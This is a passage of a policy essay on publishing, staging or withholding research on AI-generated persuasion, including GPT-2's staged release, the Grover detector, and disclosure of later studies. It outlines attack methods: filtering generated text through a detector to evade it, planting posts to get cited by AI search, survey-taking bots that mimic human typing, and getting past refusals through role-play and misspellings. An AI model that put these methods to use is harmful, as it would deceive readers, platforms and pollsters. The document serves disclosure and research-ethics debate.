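Scepticism also works better against one implausible photograph than against a large number of plausible comments. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang, argued that short generated texts would be cheap, varied and practically undetectable, and so could be used to fake public support for a position. A reader who knows this still cannot tell which of a hundred comments are real and may start to distrust them all. Zhang did allow for a short delay between publishing a paper and releasing its code for especially dangerous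 deceptive technologies, and suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date.

### Checking claims and sharing power

Open publication also lets others check whether an alarming result is true. Zhang complained that OpenAI had publicised GPT-2 with hand-picked samples. Zhang thought OpenAI's reputation made its claim credible, but warned that "even if you do not lie, others will". Zhang's article also shows how easily outsiders can make mistakes when they can't test the model themselves. Zhang had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples and, after a correction from one of GPT-2's makers, accepted that typical output was much closer to the hand-picked stories than the article had suggested.

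EFF similarly criticized OpenAI's account of the dangers as a bullet-point list with no rigorous assessment behind it. Journalists had seen the full model before the announcement, and one headline included the phrase "brace for the robot apocalypse". Outside researchers who might have corrected this coverage could not test the model.

Some results can be reproduced without a model's weights. The 2026 comparison with campaign advertisements tested seven models whose weights are not public, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. But if a company changes or withdraws a model it hosts, nobody can repeat the test on the same system, which would still be possible with a downloaded copy.

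The argument about power concerns who can do advanced research. EFF noted that such work already required computing power and data that few organisations had, and that companies had commercial reasons to keep their code and datasets private. A culture of publication put social pressure on them to share. If a respected laboratory could cite safety as a reason not to share, others might follow, and EFF feared "an arms race between corporate giants".

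Restricting publication of persuasion research could leave a company as the only party that knows how well its product changes political opinions. That is a strong reason to give independent researchers access, but a weaker reason to publish everything, because academics, auditors or election authorities could check the company's claims under structured access. The company would still decide who gets access unless someone else set the terms.

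### How a detector helps evasion

The main reply to the case for releasing Grover comes from the team's own experiments. Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the researchers ran Grover's articles through its detector and removed the ones it caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector can do the same before posting anything. Accuracy recovered only after the detector trained on many of the articles it had missed, so Shevlane and Dafoe count the result as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

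The Grover paper reports a less worrying result for long texts. Zellers and colleagues found that generating extra articles and keeping a selected subset did not work well for very long articles, of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer texts give a detector more evidence, so a few lucky word choices are not enough to evade it. Zellers made the same point about length when defending the release. He noted that in another test, on sentence completions, the best detectors struggled only with texts of two sentences or fewer. Many social media posts and forum comments are that short, so evasion is a stronger objection for fake comments than for fake news articles.

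Retraining also lags behind the attacker, because a platform has to find examples of the new text before it can train on them. Once the updated detector is public, the attacker can filter again. A platform could prevent this by keeping its updated detector private, but that is harder for the original developers when, as with Grover, the detector is an adapted copy of the generator. The team's project page, *Grover* (2019), acknowledges that strong detectors will also be strong generators. It adds that Grover is "not a panacea" and that both missed fakes and false alarms have serious consequences.

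### Openness in persuasion research since 2025

Researchers studying persuasion and influence still use the arguments made in 2019, though often to support a more limited kind of openness. Google DeepMind has taken one of the more open positions. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told a model to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour, for instance in simulated investment decisions and choices of dietary supplements.

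The company released all the materials needed to run studies with human participants by the same method, saying this would help protect people and advance the field. This meets the demand for reproducibility because other laboratories can use the materials to test their own models. The company did not offer the weights of the model that did the manipulating in its announcement.

Min, Pham and colleagues came closer to fully open publication in 2025 by releasing the code and data for *Propaganda AI*. Such releases can help defenders, as they did when Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues ran tests on material published by Yan and colleagues. They could have rebuilt the attack themselves, but using the shared version saved them work and made their results easier to compare with the original.

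Other teams defend publishing their findings but are more careful with the materials. *When Agents Persuade* (2026), a study of propaganda written by language models, argues that highlighting the risk will lead to more responsible deployment and that its simple tasks would help attackers only marginally. The team offers its training data, which includes generated propaganda, on request. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) found that many of the eight widely used models it tested would carry out unethical persuasion tasks. It calls sharing such findings essential. The team plans to inform the major model providers and reserves sensitive resources for approved researchers who accept an ethical agreement.

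*Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (2025) presents a large dataset of generated persuasion attacks for defenders to study. The paper only outlines the prompt that produced the attacks, because the researchers considered revealing it in full the greatest ethical risk of the work.

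## The case for withholding and staged release

The simplest argument for delay is that a team can never take back what it has published, but that argument alone would justify waiting forever. People who favour delay therefore have to explain what they will do with the time. They usually say they will study how others might misuse the work, warn the public and build detectors.

Those jobs are slow. Solaiman notes that staged releases follow no standard timetable and that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. A leak can also cut the delay short. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

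OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an unusually well documented test of this argument, because the company explained its decisions at each stage and let outside researchers study the full model before releasing it to the public.

### GPT-2 in four stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue an opening line for a page or more. About half its attempts were reasonable on subjects that people often discuss online, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam or fake social media posts. It pointed out that political groups were already using fake accounts and automated tools to harass people online.

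OpenAI published the smallest version of the model, with code for generating text from it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. The company knew that some groups could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. It promised to return to the subject in six months. It did not announce until May that it would release larger versions step by step.

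The last column of the table gives readers' ratings of each model's text, out of 10, which OpenAI reported in November.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Published at the same time | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Code for generating text | No score reported |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | A legal agreement for sharing models, and a technical report | 6.72 |
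| November | 1.5 billion | A detector | 6.91 |

(OpenAI's earlier posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The stages differed by audience as well as by model size. In May, OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners in AI and security. By August, according to OpenAI, four research organisations were analysing the full model. Cornell University was studying how susceptible people are to AI-generated disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying use by extremists. The University of Oregon was testing the model for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing how detectable its output was. OpenAI's technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the gaps between releases as time for weighing risks and benefits as the models grew.

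OpenAI said that before the May release it had considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help they would need, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It judged the 355-million-parameter version much less risky than the full model and thought many groups could already train an equivalent. That last reason, counterfactual possession again, is one OpenAI relied on more as the year went on.

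### What OpenAI learned between the stages

The first results on readers came in August. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, the Cornell partners, found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which of the model's texts the readers saw, much as a propagandist would, so the 72 per cent figure is a poor guide to what the model could do unattended. OpenAI said that this result, along with the Grover team's finding on propaganda, made it more cautious about releasing language models.

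Three months later, Cornell's credibility scores instead gave OpenAI a reason to release the full model. By then anyone could download the 774-million version, so OpenAI compared the full model with that one. The score had risen by 0.65 points between the 355-million and 774-million versions, but it rose by only 0.19 between the 774-million version and the full model. Withholding the full model would have denied a propagandist only that small improvement. Researchers would have lost the model they most needed for work on detection, since OpenAI found that detectors became more accurate and robust when they trained on the output of larger models.

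This reasoning is sound for a single step, but a developer could use it to justify almost any release by making the steps small enough. The full model gained 0.84 points over the 355-million-parameter version, and a committee that had looked at that number might have hesitated. A developer could avoid this problem by deciding before the first release how much total risk it would accept. In August, OpenAI had said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model or a partner's findings might change its plans, but it did not specify what result would change them.

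Credibility is also a narrow measure, because a reader can find an article believable without changing their opinion. The score doesn't reflect how many poor drafts an operator has to discard to get a good one, although OpenAI had treated the need for human help as a risk factor in May. If the full model saved a propagandist hours of editing, ratings of the finished articles might not have shown it.

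The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models, training them further on smaller collections of texts, to represent four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). The models produced synthetic propaganda for each position. Detectors did badly on individual texts, but the researchers thought detectors could still give experts reasonable suspicion that a group was using a model to generate its material. The result doesn't show whether the propaganda would recruit anyone, but it exposes a weakness of staged release, because others can adapt the model released at each stage in ways its developer never tested.

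OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's texts. The company did not think this was enough to use alone, and it had estimated in August that a working system would need between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which a model wrote 10,000, with a detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of both generated and genuine posts. It catches 9,500 of the generated posts but wrongly flags 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six of its flags are false, compared with fewer than one in ten at 99.9 per cent.

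Accuracy also depended heavily on the settings people used to generate the text, and it fell when someone had fine-tuned the model. OpenAI expected detection to get harder as models grew and recommended combining detectors with human judgement, public education and information about where a text came from. It published the detector anyway, accepting that this would help people evade it. The nine-month delay had produced a useful research tool and a clearer idea of the problem, but no ready-made defence for platforms.

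OpenAI had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but it had seen no code or instructions for such uses and no actual cases of misuse. It conceded that it could not know of every threat.

### Hype and lost reproducibility

GPT-2's unexpected jump in quality was a fair reason for OpenAI to pause before releasing it, even if the company also welcomed the publicity. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching a dialogue system's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and so being shocked to read GPT-2's long story about English-speaking unicorns. Many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI had held the model back to attract attention, according to CSET. Press coverage of research "too dangerous to release", which The Gradient described at the time, weakened OpenAI's case.

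Not all the critics thought OpenAI was plainly wrong. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching and research group fast.ai published the day after the announcement, set out a case for release but took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model. Its author thought the case for release had received too little careful attention.

The complaint about reproducibility had a more concrete basis. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, set out to rebuild the full GPT-2 model. They and their colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they could not tell whether they had filtered their web pages as OpenAI had, because OpenAI had never published its criteria. They tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers about this and about how to evaluate the model, without success.

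### Two copies of the withheld model

Two students who had never worked on language models still managed to copy the model OpenAI was withholding. Google provided the cloud computing for training, worth about $50,000, and most of the code came from Grover, whose makers had already put it online. Grover's open code therefore shortened the delay OpenAI gained by withholding its model. The copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the standard tests the students used. While OpenAI was still withholding its weights, the students published theirs because, like the Grover team, they thought others could build such a model anyway and defenders needed one.

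Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. The timing gives him some support, because delaying the last stage protected very little by November. The students had published their weights by the end of August, more than two months before OpenAI published its own, and Salesforce released its larger CTRL in September. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan so that developers could study a complete staged release.

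The evidence from the earlier months is more favourable to OpenAI. In August, OpenAI said that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. The software company Hugging Face and the makers of Grover had also adopted staged releases, and AI21 Labs, a start-up, had published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. OpenAI still found coordination awkward because it had to talk candidly about unreleased systems, often without knowing whom to approach at another organisation.

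Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, initially opposed the policy. He announced on Twitter that he had reproduced the full model and would release it in defiance of OpenAI. On 6 June 2019, he published a long essay giving his reasons and asked readers to argue with him. After discussions with OpenAI and others, he announced on 13 June that he would keep the model private.

Leahy's model turned out to be much worse than he had thought. In his *Addendum* (2019), he admits to basic evaluation mistakes, such as letting training data leak into the test. He gives corrected results in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, his model scored 43.79 and OpenAI's scored 18.67. On predicting the last word of a passage, his scored 109.47 and OpenAI's scored 8.63. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as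 the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

He still saw a reason to withhold the model, because someone might save computing time by using it as the starting point for a stronger one. He also thought that releasing it would undermine his message, and he described the decision as mostly a gesture of good faith. He had already published his code, but his technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, describes about a week of training on hardware more powerful than OpenAI's, so most people could not have produced a model from the code alone.

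Leahy's change of mind prevented little harm, if any, but it is evidence that the norm can work through persuasion, since OpenAI and its supporters won over a determined opponent with no legal power over him. Persuasion has to work on every capable group, though, and a single team that disagreed put a full-size copy online.

Falling costs have since made this kind of delay less effective, though perhaps not by as much as one popular figure suggests. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) gives the price people quote for retraining GPT-2 in 2024, but that price is for the 124-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had released on the first day.

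### What the absence of misuse can show

OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-2 was misused, which may mean that the delay worked. Propagandists lacked the best model for nine months, and in that time researchers built detectors and the public heard about the danger. But the lack of evidence is equally consistent with GPT-2 never having been dangerous enough to matter. People may also have misused the model without anyone noticing.

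The dates help a little in choosing between these explanations. From August, anyone could use the 774-million-parameter model, which readers found almost as credible as the full one, or the students' full-size copy. Propagandists therefore had access to both for more than two months before OpenAI reported in November, so the delay in releasing the full model cannot easily explain why OpenAI saw no misuse in that period. Either the models were still too unreliable to be worth the trouble, or the misuse stayed hidden. OpenAI leaned towards the first explanation and expected misuse to become more likely as text generators grew more reliable and coherent.

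Hidden misuse remains a serious possibility because influence operations try to avoid detection. OpenAI could look for public discussion and suspicious text, but it could not see what people did with the weights on their own computers. Its search would have been more informative if it had first recorded how much misuse it expected to see within a few months of releasing a dangerous model. Finding none would then have counted against that prediction. Without a prediction, supporters and critics could both say the result supported their view.

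Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later became more doubtful about acting on such forecasts. In a retrospective quoted by Willison (2024), he argues that someone can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right. He also calls it a big problem when people use imagined future risks to justify policy in the present. The worry about persuasive machine-written text has held up well, given the 2026 experiments in which commercial models outperformed campaign advertisements, but GPT-2 was probably the wrong model to worry about.

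In 2019, Clark had defended the delay with an argument that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. He told MIT Technology Review that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, also called the delay a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good in this case because others could easily copy the model, but that it might give later projects an option to consider. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of Grover, praised OpenAI's intention but questioned the publicity around the decision.

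Rehearsing on a fairly harmless model is attractive because mistakes do little harm. But if a laboratory announces a danger and none appears, people will be slower to believe the next warning, a risk that Etzioni's remark hints at. According to the reply to Zhang in The Gradient, researchers can sustain progress only if they consider how people will misuse what they release. That is a good argument for assessing each model, but it doesn't settle how long any particular one should stay private.

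### From staged weights to controlled access

Staged release only delays the loss of control over a model. OpenAI kept control of its next model, GPT-3, by not releasing the weights. In June 2020, it began offering selected developers access through an API, which let their software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's replies. OpenAI had commercial reasons for this as well as safety ones, because it could charge for use. Shevlane later described this arrangement as structured access.

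A developer can learn more about misuse of a model it hosts than of one people download. OpenAI had to search the outside world for signs that GPT-2 was being misused, whereas a company hosting a model can examine requests, investigate suspicious accounts and close them. A group trying to repeat the Middlebury experiment on a hosted model would have to send its propaganda requests to the company that forbids them. If the company searches its records carefully and finds no political misuse, that is better evidence of its absence than a lack of reports about a downloaded model, though outsiders still have to trust the company's account of what it searched.

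A university team that offers its persuasive chatbot only through an interface also avoids having to decide when to release the weights. But the team then has to maintain the server and judge applicants for as long as anyone wants access, which is difficult for a group whose funding ends in two years. The protection also lasts only as long as the weights stay secure, as Stability AI discovered.

### Persuasion and the release of deep research

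OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) lists persuasion as one of four kinds of risk that the company then scored before release. The card is a safety report on deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long, referenced reports. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, it could release a model that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. Deep research scored medium for persuasion, so the score did not block its release.

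One of the tests used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Human evaluators gave 3,000 persuasiveness ratings to replies written by people and by models. OpenAI reported that a reply from any of the models it tested, including deep research, had roughly an 80 to 90 per cent chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human reply. In a second test, deep research played a con artist trying to get money from another model, GPT-4o, and received a payment 36 per cent of the time. In a third, it had to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word and succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts, compared with 62 per cent for a smaller OpenAI model.

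None of these tests measured whether a voter changed their mind. In the first test, evaluators judged arguments addressed to someone else, and in the other two, the target was a machine. OpenAI seems to have recognised the problem. It wrote that real-world persuasion also depends on how people personalise and distribute material and on repeated exposure over time, and that it was reconsidering how to assess the risk.

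In the meantime, OpenAI argued that deep research was too slow, expensive and tightly limited to suit a mass persuasion campaign. It had also trained the model to refuse political persuasion tasks and added monitoring for influence operations. Part of this argument depends on conditions OpenAI controls. The company can raise usage limits whenever it likes, and a refusal works only until someone finds a way around it. Outside testers had already got past some of the model's refusals on other subjects through role-play, euphemisms and deliberate misspellings.

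ChatGPT subscribers had deep research months before developers could use it through the API. The system card describes OpenAI's review of persuasion but does not give it as a reason for keeping the model out of the API, so it does not support treating the gap as a delay over political persuasion. OpenAI says it took time before widening access to test selected risks further, and it lists privacy and malicious instructions hidden in web pages among its main areas of new safety work.

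OpenAI later gave developers API access to two versions of the model, with web searches priced from $10 per 1,000 calls, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. The model names in HyperAI's *OpenAI Opens Up Deep Research Model API, Cuts Web Search Prices* carry the date 26 June 2025, about four months after the system card. Developers could now build the model into their own software and automate its use. Unless OpenAI set equally strict limits on the API, this weakened the February argument about rationing and made preventing misuse depend more on refusals and monitoring.

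## The case for publishing findings while keeping back working parts

A staged release normally ends with the whole system public. Some researchers instead publish their findings immediately and withhold the operational parts indefinitely. They do this because voters, editors and pollsters need to know that a manipulation works, how well, and under what conditions, but few of them would use the prompts or tools. Someone planning to run the manipulation could use those the same day.

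Red-teamers who withhold their prompts from the public are still obliged to report their results to people who can act on them, because only that reporting can justify the attacks. If a team hides its prompts from everyone, including the company whose model generated the propaganda, it prevents others from misusing its work but leaves the public exposed to anyone who finds the same technique independently.

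### What recent teams kept back

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested whether ordinary web posts can get into the answers of AI search services such as Perplexity and ChatGPT Search, which look up web pages and write a reply with citations. The team, mostly at Fudan University, collected 17,211 citations from 10 services and found that each repeatedly cited the same sites. On the most concentrated service, 20 sites received 70.8 per cent of the citations. Of 22 publishing platforms connected with often-cited sites, 15 had only low or medium barriers to posting for newcomers.

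The researchers then invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and posted articles about it. Eight of the 10 services cited the articles within a week. The team also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The firm put out 13 posts within half an hour, and the chatbot Doubao cited one of them within another hour. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from a single purchase how often such services succeed.

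The team published these measurements but not the templates it used to generate posts, or other tools that would make misuse easier. It gave three reasons for publishing the rest: marketing firms already sell this service, the numbers help defenders more than manipulators, and platforms and policymakers could not judge the problem without them. The first reason would justify releasing the templates too, since anyone can buy something similar. The third better supports publishing the measurements without the templates, because platforms can learn how exposed they are from the measurements alone. The team was less cautious in listing 13 firms that sell this kind of marketing or something close to it, with starting prices for eight. A would-be manipulator might find that list more convenient than a template.

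Liu and colleagues left politics out of every experiment, keeping to subjects such as travel planning and smart-home products, and deleted the posts they controlled within four weeks of each phase. This made the experiments safer, but an election authority still has to guess whether planting a story about a candidate would be as easy as planting an invented concept. The team says more contested topics may require more posts or accounts with a longer history. They also did not measure whether the posts changed anyone's opinion.

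*When Agents Persuade*, a paper from New York University, takes nearly the opposite approach. It prints its propaganda prompts in an appendix for reproducibility, but its training data is available only on request. Given the prompts, GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to write any articles. The paper's classifier labelled 99 per cent of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77 per cent of those from Llama 3.1. Because the prompts are published, anyone can repeat the test on a newer model.

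The data contains pairs of articles on the same subject, one propagandistic and one not. The team used them to train Llama to avoid propaganda, and the share of its output that the classifier flagged fell from 77 to 10 per cent. Somebody could also use the pairs to train a model to produce propaganda, which is a good reason to check who is requesting them. But the team made the pairs by running its prompts on a public collection of news articles, so a competent reader with the prompts could produce a similar set. Once the prompts are published, restricting the data does very little to protect the public.

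CounterCloud, an automated disinformation system from 2023, is a stricter case. An engineer built it to find news articles and tweets that contradicted a chosen political line and to write replies, some under the names of invented journalists. The test campaign supported the United States against Russian state media and Joe Biden against Donald Trump. The system ran for three days without human help on a password-protected site and never sent the tweets it wrote. In a video about the project, the builder said that going live would have crossed a line because it would have meant actively spreading propaganda. The builder's impression, which was not based on a test with readers, was that the output was convincing 90 per cent of the time.

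*Hacking Reality* (Banias, 2023), a talk at the hacking conference Hackfest, was billed as a detailed account of how CounterCloud worked. According to the conference listing, the speaker was not releasing a tool. The builder would have liked to go further, and suggests in the video putting a clearly labelled version online, where the public could enter their own narratives and see how the system responded. People might well learn more from that than from a talk, but a website that writes propaganda on any subject a visitor chooses is a ready tool even if it is clearly labelled.

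Some teams reduce the problem by not building the most dangerous version. For ethical reasons, the New York University team tested its models in isolation and did not build agents that could plan a campaign and post the results. Olejnik's *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* describes a complete campaign run on a simulated social platform, with 1,000 AI operators among 10,000 simulated users. In one experiment the simulated users' trust in Russia rose, and in another their trust in public institutions fell. The simulation protected real people, but simulated users' reactions are weak evidence of how real users would respond.

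### Checking a result with a part missing

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that takes online surveys while posing as a person. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, gave a language model an invented identity, including age, education and home state, and had it decide how that person would answer. Separate scripts then entered the answers on the survey page, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing, including typos. The program passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions designed to catch careless people and simple bots.

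A two-sentence instruction was enough to make the program favour a political party while still reporting its assigned party loyalty. Westwood looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging about 1,600 respondents each, and calculated that between 10 and 52 biased fake respondents could have changed which candidate appeared to be ahead. This assumes that the fake respondents get into the sample, which would require creating accounts with a survey company and having the company select them.

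According to the October 2025 draft of the article, Westwood released his prompt and the code that generates and analyses the answers. He withheld the scripts that submit those answers to Qualtrics, a widely used survey website, and invited researchers to contact him about access. He argued that nobody needs the scripts to reproduce the analysis. This is true of most of his results, because he collected them without the slow form-filling stage. The scripts matter more for his claim that a program like his could get through a live survey unnoticed.

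Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complain that the withheld code makes his central claims impossible to validate. PNAS, which had published Westwood's article, rejected their reply. One of the five is employed by Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and Rothschild used to advise the company. Their complaint is too sweeping, given how much Westwood released. Their stronger point is that a fake respondent also has to build up a believable account and escape checks that companies run across many surveys. Releasing the scripts would not have shown whether a fake respondent could do this, because somebody would still have had to try them on a real panel of participants.

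In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) examined the threat without the scripts. They extended Westwood's published prompt and gave it to three commercial AI agents that can operate web pages, including ChatGPT Atlas. They also had independent experts build agents to take the survey undetected. For comparison, 211 people took the same survey in person.

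Five of the 12 detection tests were useful. Together they flagged 2.4 per cent of the people, every commercial agent that ran on its own with the extended prompt, and all six expert-built agents whose designers had not seen the tests. A seventh designer, who knew the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that passed the four tests it attempted. The designer skipped the fifth to avoid breaking web browsers' terms. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, which would deter anyone committing fraud for the payment but might not deter a government trying to influence a poll.

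Withholding the scripts therefore did not prevent a useful outside check, partly because companies had started selling agents that could fill in the forms. For the same reason, it probably did little to hinder fraudsters. But the most effective test in Zhang and colleagues' study examined how respondents typed, and Westwood had written his scripts to imitate human typing. Without the scripts, the study cannot show whether they would have passed that test.

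The seventh agent also illustrates the risk of publishing defences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowing the specific tests is particularly important for evading them, and they advise researchers to keep varying their tests. They still published their study materials, so survey companies can adopt the tests, but fraudsters can also study them.

### Who gets access

When withheld material is available only on request, the person whose claims are in doubt decides who gets to see it. In the draft of his article, Westwood tells readers to contact him but sets no criteria for granting access. The critics with the strongest motive to look for mistakes may be the ones an author trusts least.

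Each side in the dispute has accused the other of withholding what an outsider would need to check its claims. Prolific funded a study of survey responses from 13 suppliers, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study found text that a human probably had not written in under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the suppliers, and in about 16 per cent of 400 responses from the other, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate, pointed to Prolific's financial interest and said nobody could verify the results because the company had not let outside researchers use its detection tool.

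A journal or data archive could ease this by holding the withheld material and deciding requests for it under published rules. It could also run a critic's test on the original system and send back the results, so that even a critic with a commercial interest could challenge the work without receiving the scripts. This would cost money, and archives may not want to store working propaganda tools, but the expense seems justified for a study that claims polls are easy to corrupt.

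### When the description is enough

Keeping back code achieves little if readers can rebuild it from the paper. The published account of model spinning had this problem because it included the complete training procedure, and CounterCloud probably had it too. One developer had a working version of CounterCloud after a month, and converting it to run on downloadable models took two more weeks. A programmer who had heard a detailed talk about its design would have avoided much of the trial and error. AI coding tools make rebuilding even easier, and the designer of the seventh survey agent used one.

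Sometimes the finding alone is useful to an attacker. Liu and colleagues report that one article on a site that AI search services favour had more effect than over 20 similar posts elsewhere. A manipulator who reads this knows where to concentrate, even without the templates. The team could have named the favoured sites only to the search companies, but outside researchers would then have had much less to check.

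Research on detecting machine-written text faces the same difficulty. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım and Onan, 2025) compared Llama with LLaDA, a model that fills in and revises a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. Many detectors look for text that a language model finds very predictable. When the two models rephrased scientific abstracts, LLaDA's versions were about as unpredictable as the human originals, scoring 44.62 against 43.03, while Llama's scored 18.37. Tarım and Onan worried that publishing better detection methods would help people evade them. They recommended red-team testing before publication and then a staged release of the code.

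However, a staged release would not hide the result most useful to someone trying to evade detection, which is the type of model to use, because it is in the paper's abstract. The evidence for that result is also mixed, because the researchers did not run any detectors, and LLaDA's text was more predictable than Llama's when the models wrote new abstracts from a title. The study also did not include any political texts.

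Testing before publication could help a team judge whether withholding its code would limit misuse. The team could give its draft paper to a capable colleague who had not worked on the project and time how long they take to rebuild the system. If the colleague succeeds in an afternoon, withholding the code protects almost nobody, and the team has to choose between a vaguer paper and an open one. If it takes three months, withholding the code will stop many casual imitators, though not a well-funded campaign.

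### Reporting to someone who can act

Researchers who keep working parts from the public still have to get them to the organisations that can use them. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Shayne Longpre, a co-author of *FLARE-AI*, said that people usually either email a flaw discreetly to the developer and never hear of it again, or shame the company on social media.

In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a more orderly process. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises its three parts: a checklist for outside testers, action by AI companies to protect and reward them, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standardised reports to everyone affected. Testers would give companies a chance to reduce the risk before publishing their findings.

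A shared reporting route matters because one propaganda prompt often works on several companies' models, as the New York University team's did. In July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced a system that can send a single report to many recipients, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The recipients can include AI developers, sites that host models, incident databases and government agencies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive the reports, so a team with an urgent finding would still have had to contact most companies itself.

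The right recipient depends on which part of the manipulation somebody can change:

| Manipulation | Who can act | Possible fix | Who proposed or tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted posts in AI search answers | Search services | Draw on more sites, and look out for sudden clusters of new posts | Liu and colleagues |
| Propaganda written on request | Model developers | Further training to avoid it | *When Agents Persuade* |
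| Fake survey respondents | Survey companies and researchers | Check identities, limit how many surveys each person takes, and vary the detection tests | Westwood; Zhang and colleagues |

None of these remedies fixes the problem as a software patch would. Liu and colleagues did not test their suggestions, and drawing on more sites could worsen answers to narrow questions that only a few specialist sites cover well. Westwood notes that checking identities raises privacy concerns and cannot guarantee that the verified person is the one who finishes the survey. The New York University team tried the simplest remedy for propaganda, a standing instruction not to produce it, but GPT-4o wrote propaganda as often as before. Further training worked much better on Llama, but anyone who has already downloaded the original weights can keep using them.

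These differences make it hard to choose a waiting period. If a report concerns one prompt that gets past a hosted chatbot's refusals, the developer may be able to respond within weeks, so a deadline like those for software flaws makes sense. A survey company that has to re-check its participants will need longer. A team that waits for a complete fix may never publish. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all 10 search services. Six acknowledged the findings and said they would consider them in future product work, but did not commit to a change or a date.

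As with software flaws, a fixed publication date keeps a slow company from delaying the warning, but when an election is approaching, the parts of the disclosure may need different dates. Pollsters and voters benefit most from knowing about fake respondents before the vote, while the details that would help someone create them can wait until afterwards or remain private.

### Legal protection for testers

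A researcher who asks a chatbot for 1,000 propaganda articles looks much like a propagandist to the AI company that runs it. The company may close the account or threaten legal action. Bugcrowd, a firm that connects companies with security testers, warns that broad readings of a provider's terms of service can discourage people from looking for flaws. For example, the terms may forbid automated data collection, which a study of thousands of chatbot answers is likely to need.

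*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks companies to make two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbour for good-faith research in the public interest that follows established practice for disclosing security flaws. The other is to protect the researchers' accounts from termination. The paper's most important condition is that a company should not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. This matters especially in political research because a company may not welcome evidence that its chatbot can move voters.

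The condition refers to established practice, but researchers have not agreed on one for political persuasion. A team that publishes its findings after 30 days and keeps back its prompts could not be sure it had met the condition. Companies would need to state in advance what they expect, including how long testers should wait before publishing and whether they may describe a method that still works.

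A company can also make promises only for itself. It cannot consent on behalf of the forum where a team posts its comments, or the people who read them, such as the Reddit users whom University of Zurich researchers tried to persuade without telling them. In their proposal, Longpre and colleagues expect testers not to harm real users, but researchers studying persuasion may set out to change what those users believe.

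## The case for judging how the research was done

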